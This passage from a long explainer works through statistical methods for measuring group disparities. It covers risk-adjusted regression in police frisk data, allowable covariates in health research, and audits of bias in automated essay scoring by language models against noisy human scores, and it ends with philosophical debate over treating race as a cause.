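Gaebler and colleagues then analysed 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for the details of the case and criminal history, the rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white people, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. In a separate analysis by gender, the rate for men was 2.5 points higher than for similar women. These estimates concern only the charging decision.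 The police may have discriminated in making the arrests, and prosecutors may have relied on evidence missing from the data.

The approach is harder to apply when one person makes every decision. A teacher who scores students and then recommends some for an advanced class has usually formed an impression of each student's group before scoring, so it is unclear what it would mean to change that impression between the two steps.

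### Too few controls and too many

Analysts can make two opposite errors when choosing control variables. Omitted-variable bias occurs when they leave out a relevant factor that differs between groups, such as payment history in a study of loans. Included-variable bias, a term from the law professor Ian Ayres, occurs when they control for a factor that does not justify the decision.

Jung and colleagues illustrate the second error with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. In 1955 the company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most Black employees. The court found that the requirement had little relation to job performance. As Ayres pointed out, a regression that controlled for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial disparity, because it would have compared only people with the same education. But the employees were challenging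 the diploma rule itself. A test that an employer uses to screen applicants raises the same problem.

Jung and colleagues propose a remedy called risk-adjusted regression. The analyst first uses all the available information, including race, to predict the outcome that would justify the decision, then compares how the groups are treated while holding only this prediction constant. A diploma or a test score therefore counts only as far as it helps to predict performance. Finally, the analyst checks how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

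They applied this to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is carrying a weapon, so the relevant prediction is the chance of finding one. The table gives the results from the paper's 2019 version.

| What the analyst holds constant | Odds that police frisked a stopped Black or Hispanic person, relative to a white person |
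|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 |
| Everything officers recorded before the frisk, apart from hair and eye colour | about 1.2 |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | about 2 |

The full set of controls reduces the disparity because it includes reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded at different rates for different races but which hardly predicted weapons. Adjusting for risk makes the disparity larger than the raw figure, because an estimated 2.7% of stopped white people carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of stopped Black people and 1.7% of stopped Hispanic people. The disparities persisted when Jung and colleagues allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

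The regression with every control is still useful for comparing how people with the same recorded characteristics are treated. Jung and colleagues also built an artificial population in which race had no direct influence on who was frisked, and the full regression correctly found almost no difference in treatment. But the reasons for frisking were poorly matched to risk. Among people with the same chance of carrying a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people.

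In the third numerical case, risk adjustment reveals a gap that matching on the score would hide. The best prediction of later performance is 0.5S + 0.5R, so applicants with equal predictions differ in score by one point. If the college sets priority equal to the score, the gap in priority at equal predicted performance is −1, which equals the test's deduction.

Holding predicted proficiency constant doesn't always work so well. In the worked example with noisy scoring, a prediction of proficiency from score and group would be 0.06 points lower for members of the disadvantaged group than for others with the same score. Among applicants with equal predictions, those in the disadvantaged group would therefore have scores 0.075 points higher. An analyst would report a slight preference for the disadvantaged group, even though the machine marks its members down.

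Risk adjustment also needs a reliable measure of the outcome. Police know whether a frisk turned up a weapon, but college grades are a less reliable measure of success. The outcome is also known only for people the police frisked or the college admitted, so predictions for everyone else depend on assumptions about selection. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues' later version of the paper, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, therefore calculates how far the true disparity could be from the estimate for a given average error in predicted risk.

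### Allowable covariates

Health researchers have long had to decide which differences to adjust for. A report by the American Institute of Medicine defined disparities in care as racial or ethnic differences that are not due to certain factors, such as clinical need and patients' preferences. Duan, Meng and colleagues (2008), in *Disparities in defining disparities*, call such factors allowable covariates and all others non-allowable. The same factor can be allowable in one study and not in another. Access to care might be allowable in a study of how doctors treat the patients who arrive, but not in a study of whether the health system reaches everyone. By the same reasoning, a test score could be allowable in a study of admissions officers but not in a study of the schools that prepared the applicants.

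Even when researchers agree on which variables are allowable, they can disagree on the size of the disparity. Duan and colleagues give an example from American surveys of mental health, in which 14.39% of non-Latino white people and 6.75% of Afro-Caribbean people had used services in the past year, a gap of −7.64 percentage points. They counted clinical need as an allowable variable, but not being an immigrant. The two groups had nearly identical overall rates of need, at 41.28% and 41.18%, so equalising them only changes the gap to −7.62 points.

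Immigrants had less need than people born in the United States. Most of the Afro-Caribbean people were immigrants, compared with fewer than 5% of the white people. Among those born in the United States, 55.75% of the Afro-Caribbean people and 41.62% of the white people had a clinical need. Among immigrants, the rates were 33.90% and 30.91%. If Afro-Caribbean people had had the same level of need as white people of the same origin, 5.55% would have used services, and the gap would have been −8.84 points.

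Duan and colleagues prefer the second figure because being an immigrant may affect a person's clinical need, but clinical need cannot affect where someone was born. The first calculation suits cases where allowable covariates influence non-allowable ones.

The choice matters far more in the worked example. If proficiency is allowable and background resources are not, equalising proficiency across both groups as a whole leaves a score gap of −0.1. Equalising it only among students with the same resources leaves a gap of −0.6, because lower proficiency caused by a shortage of resources still counts as part of the disparity. Someone who accepts proficiency as a reason for different scores therefore still has to decide whether this includes differences in proficiency caused by poverty.

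Jackson and colleagues (*Sociological Methods & Research*, 2025) propose a target study that samples people who are already alike on the allowable covariates. It does not imagine changing anyone's characteristics, so it avoids assumptions about which covariate causes which. If calculus is allowable, and 30% of disadvantaged applicants and 60% of other applicants have taken it, the study samples from the second group unevenly. It draws those who took calculus at half the normal rate (30/60) and those who did not at 1.75 times the normal rate (70/40), so that 30% of each group's sample has taken calculus. Differences in family income remain, because the study does not match on income.

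The target study makes weaker assumptions, but it only describes the disparity between comparable people and does not estimate what any change would achieve. The result can also depend on which group is used as the standard. If the disparity differs between students who took calculus and those who did not, the average disparity will depend on the share of calculus students in the standard group.

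### Equal accuracy across groups

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictive model will generally perform differently in groups whose circumstances differ. Evaluators nonetheless often treat equal accuracy across groups as a sign of fairness.

A model might use school records to predict which students will graduate. In both group A and group B, 90% of students with strong records graduate and 50% of those with weak records do, so the best possible model is right 90% of the time for strong records and 50% of the time for weak ones. If three-quarters of group A and one-quarter of group B have strong records, that model's accuracy is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and no model using these records could do better for either group. A model that was right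 60% of the time in both groups would look fairer but be needlessly inaccurate for group A.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled evaluation, which reweights the whole population to match one group on a chosen variable. Here, giving the whole population group B's mix of records would bring its accuracy down to 60%, so the records account for the difference. The right variable depends on the causal diagram:

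- If the recorded characteristics predict the outcome in the same way for every group, the analyst should hold those characteristics constant.
- If the outcome produces the characteristics, as proficiency produces answers on a test, and does so in the same way for every group, the analyst should hold the outcome constant. This works only if the model does not use group membership.
- In other cases, neither is generally enough. The analyst can still hold the model's own prediction constant, which tests whether a given prediction means the same chance of success in every group.

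In American census data, the recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when the models predicted income than when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other characteristics predicted enrolment differently across groups.

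A bad model can also pass a controlled evaluation. Tossing a coin would predict graduation correctly half the time for every kind of record in both groups, so no difference between the groups would remain after reweighting. A model may also pass the test among the people studied but fail it in the wider population if the chance of appearing in the data depends on both the outcome and group membership.

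### Deciding whether to control for a score

An analyst can approach the choice in the following order.

1. Identify the decision under examination. If the question is whether an admissions officer treated applicants differently after receiving their scores, hold the score constant. If it is whether the whole process, including the test, put a group at a disadvantage, do not, because matching would remove the test's contribution.
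2. Draw a causal diagram and look for anything unrecorded that influences both the score and the outcome, as skill does in the third numerical case. If there is such a factor, the difference at equal scores may still be useful for prediction, but it is not an estimate of how anyone treated the groups after the test.
3. Decide whether the score is an allowable covariate. If it is acceptable only because it predicts performance, hold predicted performance constant instead, provided that the record of performance is trustworthy.
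4. Find out how people entered the data. If only admitted students appear, either limit the conclusion to them or justify the assumptions needed to extend it. Check too that both groups include people at each score.
5. Calculate how an error in the score would change the result. When priority rises one point for each point of score, the gap at equal proficiency is the gap at equal scores plus the scoring error. If a college adds 0.1 points for the disadvantaged group and the scoring error could be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.2, the gap at equal proficiency lies between +0.05 and −0.1. The analyst could not then say which group the college's decisions favour.

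## Comparing machine scores with human scores across groups

To estimate a machine's scoring errors on essays, testing organisations usually compare its scores with those that people gave the same responses. This comparison can reveal faults in the scoring engine, but it can also indicate bias where none exists, mainly because human scores are noisy, sometimes coarse and possibly biased themselves.

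### The usual audit

For each group, an analyst subtracts the average human score (H̄) from the average machine score (M̄) and divides by a standard deviation (s):

standardised difference = (M̄ − H̄) / s

If a group's average score is 3.2 from the machine and 3.3 from people, and the standard deviation is 1, the standardised difference is −0.1. In 2012 David Williamson and colleagues recommended keeping this difference below 0.10 in either direction for every group. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, call this comparison the most common fairness check in their experience. The differences in the Texas Education Agency's 2024 audit were all small enough to pass.

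Audits also report how often the machine and human scorers agree. PARCC, a school exam that several American states shared, required exact agreement on at least 65% of responses and a correlation of at least 0.70. Such figures are weak evidence of fairness. If a machine agreed with people 75% of the time for 95% of students but never for a group that made up the other 5%, overall agreement would still be about 71%.

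The standardised difference is at least computed separately for each group, but it can flag a machine that treats equally proficient people alike. A model trained to minimise its average squared error pulls uncertain scores toward the overall average. If it accounts for 80% of the variance in proficiency, each point of proficiency above or below the average moves its score by only 0.8 points. A group whose proficiency is half a point above the average will then score 0.4 points above average on the machine's scores and 0.5 points above on the human scores, a difference of −0.1. A group half a point below the average will have a difference of +0.1. With a standard deviation of 1, both groups reach Williamson's threshold, although the model does not use group membership.

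Johnson and McCaffrey show that rescaling the machine's scores to the same average and spread as the human scores removes this effect only when the machine's scores correlate with the true human score exactly as strongly as a single human score does. The true human score is the average a response would receive from all possible scorers.

### Matching on a noisy human score

An analyst can instead check whether the machine gives the same score to people from different groups who have the same human score. Matching people on human scores only approximates matching them on proficiency (T), because human scores contain noise: another scorer might have given the same response a different score.

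Suppose that average proficiency is 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other, a gap of 1 point. Human scores are unbiased and have a reliability of 0.8 within each group, which means that 80% of their variance comes from proficiency and the rest is noise. Among people in group g with a human score of h, average proficiency is

E[T | H = h, g] = μ_g + 0.8(h − μ_g) = 0.8h + 0.2μ_g,

where μ_g is the group's average. The term 0.8h is the same for both groups, so the difference between them is

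0.2 × (−0.5) − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.2.

A machine that reported everyone's proficiency exactly would therefore give members of the lower-scoring group 0.2 points less, on average, than other people with the same human score. Among people with a human score of 0, for example, average proficiency is 0.1 in the higher-scoring group and −0.1 in the lower-scoring group, so human scoring error lowered the first group's scores slightly on average and raised the second group's. The machine's scores don't contain this error, and an analyst who treated the human scores as accurate would mistake the resulting difference for bias.

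In general, this matching error equals (1 − reliability) × the gap in proficiency. It disappears only if human scores contain no noise or the groups are equally proficient.

The table applies both audits to four imaginary machines. Each figure is the lower-scoring group's result minus the higher-scoring group's result, in points.

| Machine | Machine average minus human average | Gap at equal human scores | Gap at equal proficiency |
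|---|---|---|---|
| Reports proficiency exactly | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Pulls every score a fifth of the way to the overall average | +0.2 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Reports proficiency but adds 0.2 points for the lower-scoring group | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Copies human scorers who take 0.1 points off the lower-scoring group | 0 | −0.22 | −0.1 |

Only the machine that favours the lower-scoring group by 0.2 points passes the matched comparison. The machine that copies biased scorers passes the comparison of averages. The comparison of averages also gives the same result for an unbiased machine that compresses its scores and a machine that adds points for a group.

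### Correcting for the noise

Johnson and McCaffrey correct the matching error with an errors-in-variables regression. As in the earlier comparisons at equal scores, the gap in machine scores at equal human scores is

gap in M − b × gap in H,

where b is the slope of machine scores on human scores within groups. Noise in the human scores makes this slope too shallow. In the example, suppose that proficiency has a variance of 1 within each group and noise has a variance of 0.25. For the machine that reports proficiency exactly, b is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and the gap is −1 − 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2. If the analyst subtracts the noise variance from the denominator, b becomes 1 / (1.25 − 0.25) = 1 and the gap is zero.

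The analyst can estimate the noise variance if two people have independently scored some of the responses. The average squared difference between their scores is twice the noise variance, or 0.5 in this example. Johnson and McCaffrey also describe a structural equation model for testing whether the relationship between machine scores and true human scores has the same intercept, slope and leftover variance in every group.

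They tried both methods on middle-school students' answers to three reading questions, with more than 16,000 answers per question. A second person had scored about 5% of the answers. The scoring model was simple and used pairs of adjacent characters. On two questions, the largest difference in machine scores between racial or ethnic groups with equal true human scores was less than 0.06 points. The third question required students to compare two positions and argue which was more persuasive. On that question, the model scored Asian students 0.22 points higher, on a four-point scale, than American Indian and Alaska Native students with equal true human scores.

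The model's features may explain why. Four of the five letter pairs that most favoured Asian students appear in words from the question itself, such as "two" and "persuasive", which Asian students were more likely to repeat. The model also tended to give higher scores to answers with more different letter pairs, and answers by Asian students contained 127 on average, compared with 82 for American Indian and Alaska Native students. This difference alone contributed about 0.07 points.

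A penalty for group differences during training removed most of the disparity. It also reduced the share of variance in true human scores that the model accounted for, from 62% to about 60%. Johnson and McCaffrey thought it might be best not to use automated scoring for this question, or to look for a model with different features.

Studies that match on human scores without correcting for noise in those scores are harder to interpret. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained XLNet, a language model, to score persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, and tested it on 10,356 other essays. Among students with the same human score, XLNet scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than white students and girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys. The human scores already differed in the same directions, so Kwako and Ormerod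 concluded that the model slightly magnified existing gaps.

A fair model could produce the same pattern. Agreement between two human scorers of these essays was 0.745, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If that is roughly the reliability of one person's score, the average of two scores has a reliability of about 0.85 (2 × 0.745 / 1.745), and the matching error is 15% of the gap in proficiency. A gap of about half a standard deviation between white and Black students would then account for the whole difference of 0.07. XLNet may still be biased, but noise alone would also magnify the existing gap slightly.

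Controlling for human scores can also reverse a comparison between engines. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) used 541 essays by American third- and fourth-graders, with total scores from 6 to 30, to compare PEG with the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. PEG combines more than 800 linguistic features with deep learning. Its scores were on average 0.7 points further from the human score for English learners than for other students, while the language models showed no significant difference in total scores. Once the human score was held constant, knowing whether a student was an English learner no longer significantly improved predictions of PEG's errors, but it did for all three language models.

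Both results can be correct. An engine that makes larger errors on weak essays will make larger errors for a group that writes more of them, and controlling for the human score removes that difference. The effects for the language models were small, adding between 0.9% and 1.6% to the variance explained. They also concern the size of the errors, not their direction, so they do not show whether English learners gained or lost points.

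### Bias in the human scores

Correcting for random noise does not help if human scorers consistently favour one group. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) therefore distinguishes measurement bias, which can already be present in the human scores, from algorithmic bias, which the machine introduces.

At equal proficiency, the two add up:

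total bias = bias of the human scorers + difference between the machine and the human scorers.

Suppose human scorers give a group's essays 0.1 points less than those of equally proficient writers in other groups, and the machine gives the group's essays 0.1 points more than the human scorers do. The machine's scores are then unbiased, but an audit against the human scores would show a bias of 0.1 points in the group's favour.

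An analyst therefore has to check the human scores first, against some other evidence of proficiency. One option is to test the human-scored essay for DIF like any other question, by matching students on the rest of the exam. The analyst can then compare the machine score with the true human score, using the correction for noise. Johnson and McCaffrey insist on this order because their methods assume that the human scorers are fair. The first check will mislead if the rest of the exam is unfair.

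Many essay collections do not allow the first check. The collection Kwako and Ormerod used has no separate set of unbiased questions, so they limit their claims to whether XLNet adds bias relative to human scores. They acknowledge that XLNet could be fairer than the human scorers even though it magnified the gaps.

Johnson and colleagues argue that a model should learn to predict the average of several people's scores instead of one person's. Averaging reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias that all the scorers share. LaFlair notes in a discussion of the Duolingo English Test that a model can also learn to avoid extreme scores if its human scorers avoid them.

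### Compressed scores in the GPT-4o study

A machine that rarely gives extreme scores can appear to penalise a high-scoring group. This matters when interpreting *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024), which tested how well GPT-4o, then a new OpenAI model, scored essays without being given any scored examples. The Hechinger Report published results from a June 2024 draft.

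GPT-4o scored 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. It used the same 1-to-6 scoring guide as the human scorers and had no information about the students' race or ethnicity. The average score was 3.7 from human scorers and 2.8 from GPT-4o. Asian American students averaged 4.3 from human scorers and 3.2 from GPT-4o, which is 1.1 points lower, compared with about 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students. Asian American students still had the highest machine scores of any group, but their lead over the overall average shrank from 0.6 points to 0.4.

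Uniform compression would account for those figures. If GPT-4o's score rose by only two-thirds of a point for each additional point from the human scorers, a lead of 0.6 would become 0.4. But the shortfall would then be smaller for Black students than for white students, because the human scorers gave Black students lower scores on average. If the human averages differed by 0.3 points, for example, the shortfalls would differ by 0.1. The reported shortfalls were about the same, although rounding could hide a difference of that size.

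Compression may also have been stronger near the top of the scale. People gave 732 essays the maximum score of 6, and GPT-4o gave that score to three. GPT-4o also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that people had scored 5, so the compression also affected essays below the maximum score.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra shortfall for Asian Americans could arise even if GPT-4o scored equally good essays the same regardless of race. The calculation assumes that human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, both among all students and among Asian Americans. With averages of 3.7 and 4.3, about 23% of all students and 43% of Asian Americans would receive a 5 or a 6. If GPT-4o took one point more off those essays than off the rest, the average shortfall would be about 0.2 points larger for Asian Americans than for all students, which is the size of the extra shortfall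 in the study.

The calculation shows only that compression could explain the result. A direct test would compare Asian American students with others at each level of human score, after correcting for noise. An errors-in-variables regression with a single slope would remove uniform compression, but not compression concentrated at the top. Johnson and Zhang reported adjusting for randomness in the human ratings. They considered the extra penalty large enough to take seriously, but did not know what caused it.

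Other engines have erred in the opposite direction. According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that e-rater, an older engine from the Educational Testing Service, tended to inflate the scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on an English-language test. An engine from a 2021 competition, built on the language model BERT, gave Asian American students higher scores on a reading test than people did. Compression toward the middle cannot explain higher scores for a high-scoring group. The direction of the difference evidently depends on the engine and the task, so a finding about GPT-4o cannot replace an audit of a newer model.

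Scored examples might reduce compression in a model's scores, but they don't guarantee that it will use the scale as people do. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes a test in which ChatGPT received a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had earned that score. ChatGPT's scores still covered a different range from the human scores.

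Compression may do harm even if it explains the whole result. A programme that admitted only students with a score of 6 would have had 732 candidates under the human scores and three under GPT-4o's.

### Coarse bands in the TOEFL study

Some essay collections record only a broad level for each essay, which makes matching even less precise. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, examined 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. The scoring model was a version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, further trained on 480 other essays.

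At least two trained people had scored each TOEFL essay from 1 to 5, but the public data contain only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). Gayed placed the model's scores in the same bands, and the model's band matched the human band for 78% of essays.

Within each band, the model's scores differed by first language, and the order of the languages was similar in all three bands. Averaged over the bands, essays by German speakers scored 0.55 standard deviations above the average for their band, while essays by Japanese and Korean speakers scored 0.34 below it. The uneven mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain these differences. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays (56 and 52), but Korean speakers' essays scored 0.34 below the band average and Spanish speakers' essays scored 0.11 above it.

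The effect on accuracy depended on the band. Of the essays that people had placed in the low band, the model put 48% of the 321 by speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) in that band, compared with 66% of the 500 by Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers. In the high band, the model agreed with people on 86% of essays by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Overall agreement was similar for German and Japanese speakers, at 77% and 79%, so comparing only those figures would have revealed almost no problem.

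Gayed offers two explanations. European-language writers may really write better within each band, for instance because more of those in the high band deserve a 5 than a 4. Alternatively, the model may respond to features of writing associated with a first language, such as sentence structure or typical errors, in ways the scoring guide does not justify. Gayed concludes that the data cannot fully separate these explanations and that both may be true.

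The shares of essays in each band give some idea of how much the coarse bands could contribute. People placed 43% of the European-language essays in the high band, 49% in the medium band and 7% in the low band. For the East Asian languages, the shares were 22%, 63% and 15%. If human scores in each region follow a bell curve, these shares imply averages of about 3.6 for the European languages and 3.1 for the East Asian languages.

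We can then estimate the gap that a machine would show within each band if it measured proficiency exactly. The table compares these estimates with the gaps in Gayed's data. The last two columns also allow for noise in the human scores.

| Human band | Gap Gayed found | Coarse bands only | Bands and reliability of 0.8 | Bands and reliability of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
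| Medium | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

On these assumptions, coarse bands alone account for half of the gap in the high band but very little in the low band. Unmatched proficiency accounts for between half and three-quarters of each gap if reliability is 0.8, and for nearly all of the gap in the low and high bands and most in the medium band if it is 0.6. Two or more people scored each essay, which makes a reliability as low as 0.6 less plausible. The model also tended to pull scores toward the middle, which should have made the gaps smaller. Some bias therefore seems likely, but it is probably much smaller than the raw gaps.

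Gayed points out that an earlier study of a different model, a version of GPT-3.5, also found that essays by German speakers gained most relative to human scores. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model. But the earlier study used essays from the same collection, so real differences within the bands could explain its result too. As Gayed says, the original half-point scores or new human ratings of a sample of essays would be better evidence. The half-point scores would avoid the problem of coarse bands, but an analyst would still have to correct for noise.

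### Changing the name or the style

Experiments can avoid the matching problem by giving a model two versions of the same essay. Differences in proficiency then cannot affect the comparison, and an experimenter does not need human scores to detect a difference between the model's scores.

One design keeps the text the same and changes only the writer's stated identity. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of research on language models in education, reports that prompts with names associated with men led to more confident or positive assessments than equivalent prompts with names associated with women. If nothing else in the prompt differs, the name must have caused the difference in assessments.

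This design identifies the effect of giving the model the writer's identity, but it cannot detect bias that enters through the writing. GPT-4o scored the 13,121 essays without information on the students' race or ethnicity, so bias against a stated identity cannot explain the larger shortfall for Asian Americans. An engine that never receives names would automatically pass a name-swapping test, and an agency whose engine failed the test could remove the names.

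An essay can still contain clues to its writer's background after names are removed. Kwako and Ormerod tested whether XLNet's internal representation of an essay could predict the writer's demographic group. The predictions were mostly weak, but for one essay question they identified English learners quite well, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This does not show that XLNet used the information when it assigned scores.

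Another design keeps the content of an answer and changes its style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Two models scored all the answers from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar and style. The table shows how many points essays lost on average with each change.

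| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties in essays were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, most changes made little difference, and the only significant penalty was 0.40 points from Qwen for non-native phrasing in mathematics. The instruction to ignore style therefore did not prevent penalties in essays.

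These results are strong evidence that the rewriting lowered the scores, but weaker evidence that style alone did so. Changing the style of an essay without changing its argument is harder than rewording the solution to an equation. An informal version may lose a qualification or make a claim less precise. Jadhav and colleagues assigned human scores to each question, not to each version, so the study does not show whether people following the same instructions would also have given the rewritten essays lower scores. If people scored both versions without knowing which was the original, their scores would help to distinguish a fault in the model from a change in the content.

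A style penalty may also be legitimate. STAAR essays earn points for language conventions, so an engine that ignored grammar there would measure the wrong thing. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, use typos for two different tests. Ten random typos should hardly affect a score for overall writing quality, while 50 should lower it. They emphasise that deciding which changes are irrelevant requires a theory of good writing.

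How much a penalty for a style biases scores against a group also depends on how often members of each group write that way. If 30% of one group's essays and 5% of another's contained non-native phrasing like that in the experiment, a penalty of 1.35 points would contribute about 0.34 points to the gap between the groups (0.25 × 1.35). Real groups differ in many features, and some of these may raise scores, as repeating words from the question did in Johnson and McCaffrey's data. An experiment that changes one feature can therefore show a large penalty even if an audit of real essays shows little overall difference between the groups.

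## Whether group membership can be treated as a cause

Causal definitions of bias compare the score a student received with the score the same student would have received as a member of another group. A testing agency can change a scoring engine, a question or the name on an essay, but it cannot change a student's race or sex, so some statisticians conclude that the comparison is meaningless. Some philosophers and legal scholars reject it for a different reason, which would still apply if a student's race or sex could be changed.

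### The manipulability objection

The statistician Paul Holland gave the objection its best-known form in 1986, with the slogan "no causation without manipulation". The argument runs as follows.

1. The effect of a cause is the difference between two outcomes for the same person, one with the cause and one without it.
2. Both outcomes are well defined only if the person could have been in either situation, so a cause has to be something an experimenter could assign, at least in principle.
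3. Nobody can assign a person's race or sex.
4. Therefore "the effect of race on this student's score" has no defined value.

In the worked example, the two outcomes are S(1) and S(0), a student's scores inside and outside the disadvantaged group. An analyst observes only one of them, as in any causal study. In a trial of a new textbook, nobody sees how a student who used it would have scored with the old one. That missing score is still well defined, and random assignment allows researchers to estimate the textbook's average effect. If Holland is right, the missing score is not defined when the proposed cause is race, so more data would not help.

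Holland (2003) argues in *Causation and Race* that it is a mistake to interpret a regression coefficient on race as an effect of race. Holland still gives race an important role in causal research, because an intervention can affect groups differently. Suppose an exam board replaces "tricycle" with "three-wheeled bike" in an algebra question, and the share of correct answers rises from 48% to 60% among English learners and from 68% to 70% among other students. The rewording is a cause in Holland's sense, and its effect is 12 percentage points for English learners and 2 for other students. The difference suggests that the original wording put English learners at a disadvantage, and the board can conclude this without estimating an effect of being an English learner.

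### The constructivist objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the assumption that two people can differ in race alone and be the same in every other relevant way. Kohler-Hausmann considers this a bigger problem than the practical difficulty of changing race. The title refers to a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white makeup to find out how people treat a white man in New York. Researchers do something similar when they send employers identical résumés with different names, and the usual interpretation of such studies relies on the same assumption.

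On the constructivist view, slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law created racial categories, which do not reflect natural biological divisions, and present-day institutions maintain them. Part of being Black in the United States is having a certain position in these social arrangements. If an analyst imagines changing a student's race but leaves the student's neighbourhood, schooling and family history as they were, a constructivist would say that the analyst has changed only something like skin colour or a name, not the student's race.

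In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex and race to religion. Catholic beliefs and practices are part of what being a Catholic is, so being a Catholic does not cause them in the way that a virus causes a fever. They think sex and race are also partly made up of social patterns, which creates a difficulty for causal diagrams. A diagram's arrows are supposed to be modular, meaning that an analyst can remove one and leave the others unchanged. A diagram of university admissions might have one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to career objectives. Modularity implies that either arrow could be removed without changing what "sex" means. If such social patterns help to define the category, removing the arrow changes the category too.

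The same difficulty affects the direct effect of −0.1 in the worked example. To define it, the analyst imagines a student who belongs to the disadvantaged group but has the proficiency of someone whose teachers never expected less of them. If facing low expectations is part of belonging to the group, it is unclear in what sense this student belongs to it.

### Choosing a counterpart

Hu illustrates the difficulty in *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019) with the example of Jamal, a Black third-year high school student with a 3.7 grade average who applies for a job. To find out whether the employer treated him fairly, an analyst has to decide what his white counterpart would be like. Hu suggests three possibilities.

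| Counterpart | School | Grade average | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Jamal's school, which Hu describes as mainly Black | 3.7 | None |
| Greg 1 | Jamal's school | 3.9 | Average gap between Black and white students at that school |
| Greg 2 | A nearby school, which Hu describes as mainly white | 3.82 | Average gap between Black and white students nationwide |

(The schools are real but mostly Hispanic, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Jessica Hullman's *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*. The argument doesn't depend on this.)

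Suppose the employer calls back everyone with an average of at least 3.85. Jamal does not get a call. Greg and Greg 2 would not get one either, but Greg 1 would, so the employer discriminated only if Greg 1 is the right counterpart. The adjustments use different averages, all of which are observed facts, so data cannot determine which adjustment is correct.

The typical disadvantaged student in the worked example also has several possible counterparts. The student scores 0.1 points lower than someone of equal proficiency, 0.3 lower than someone with the same resources who never faced low expectations, and 0.8 lower than someone who never faced low expectations and has the other group's average resources.

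Hu argues that people first judge which outcomes are unjust and then choose causal paths to match, so it is unclear what the causal reasoning adds. This goes too far for some questions about tests. Parents and a testing agency may agree that a machine should not penalise one of two equally proficient students, yet not know whether it does or by how much. Hu's argument is more persuasive against counterfactual fairness, which requires an analyst to describe how a student's whole life would have differed had they belonged to another group.

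Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. Most people believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment whether they are called Greg or Jamal, and the experiments show employers violating that principle. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), Hu contrasts these experiments with an imaginary one on the names Katie and Claire. A difference in callbacks between Katies and Claires would be strange, but few people would call it discrimination, because those names do not correspond to groups with a history of unequal treatment.

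### Replies to the objections

Judea Pearl rejects the second premise of Holland's argument because he does not think an intervention has to be something a person could carry out. The moon's gravity causes tides, although nobody can change it. A causal model specifies what would happen if a variable had a different value, and that variable can be sex or race.

The moon example answers Holland well but the constructivists less well. Physicists can calculate the tides on an Earth without a moon because they know what else would stay the same, but no comparable theory determines what would stay the same if a student's race were different. Pearl also cites a court ruling that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same", but the constructivists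 object to that last condition.

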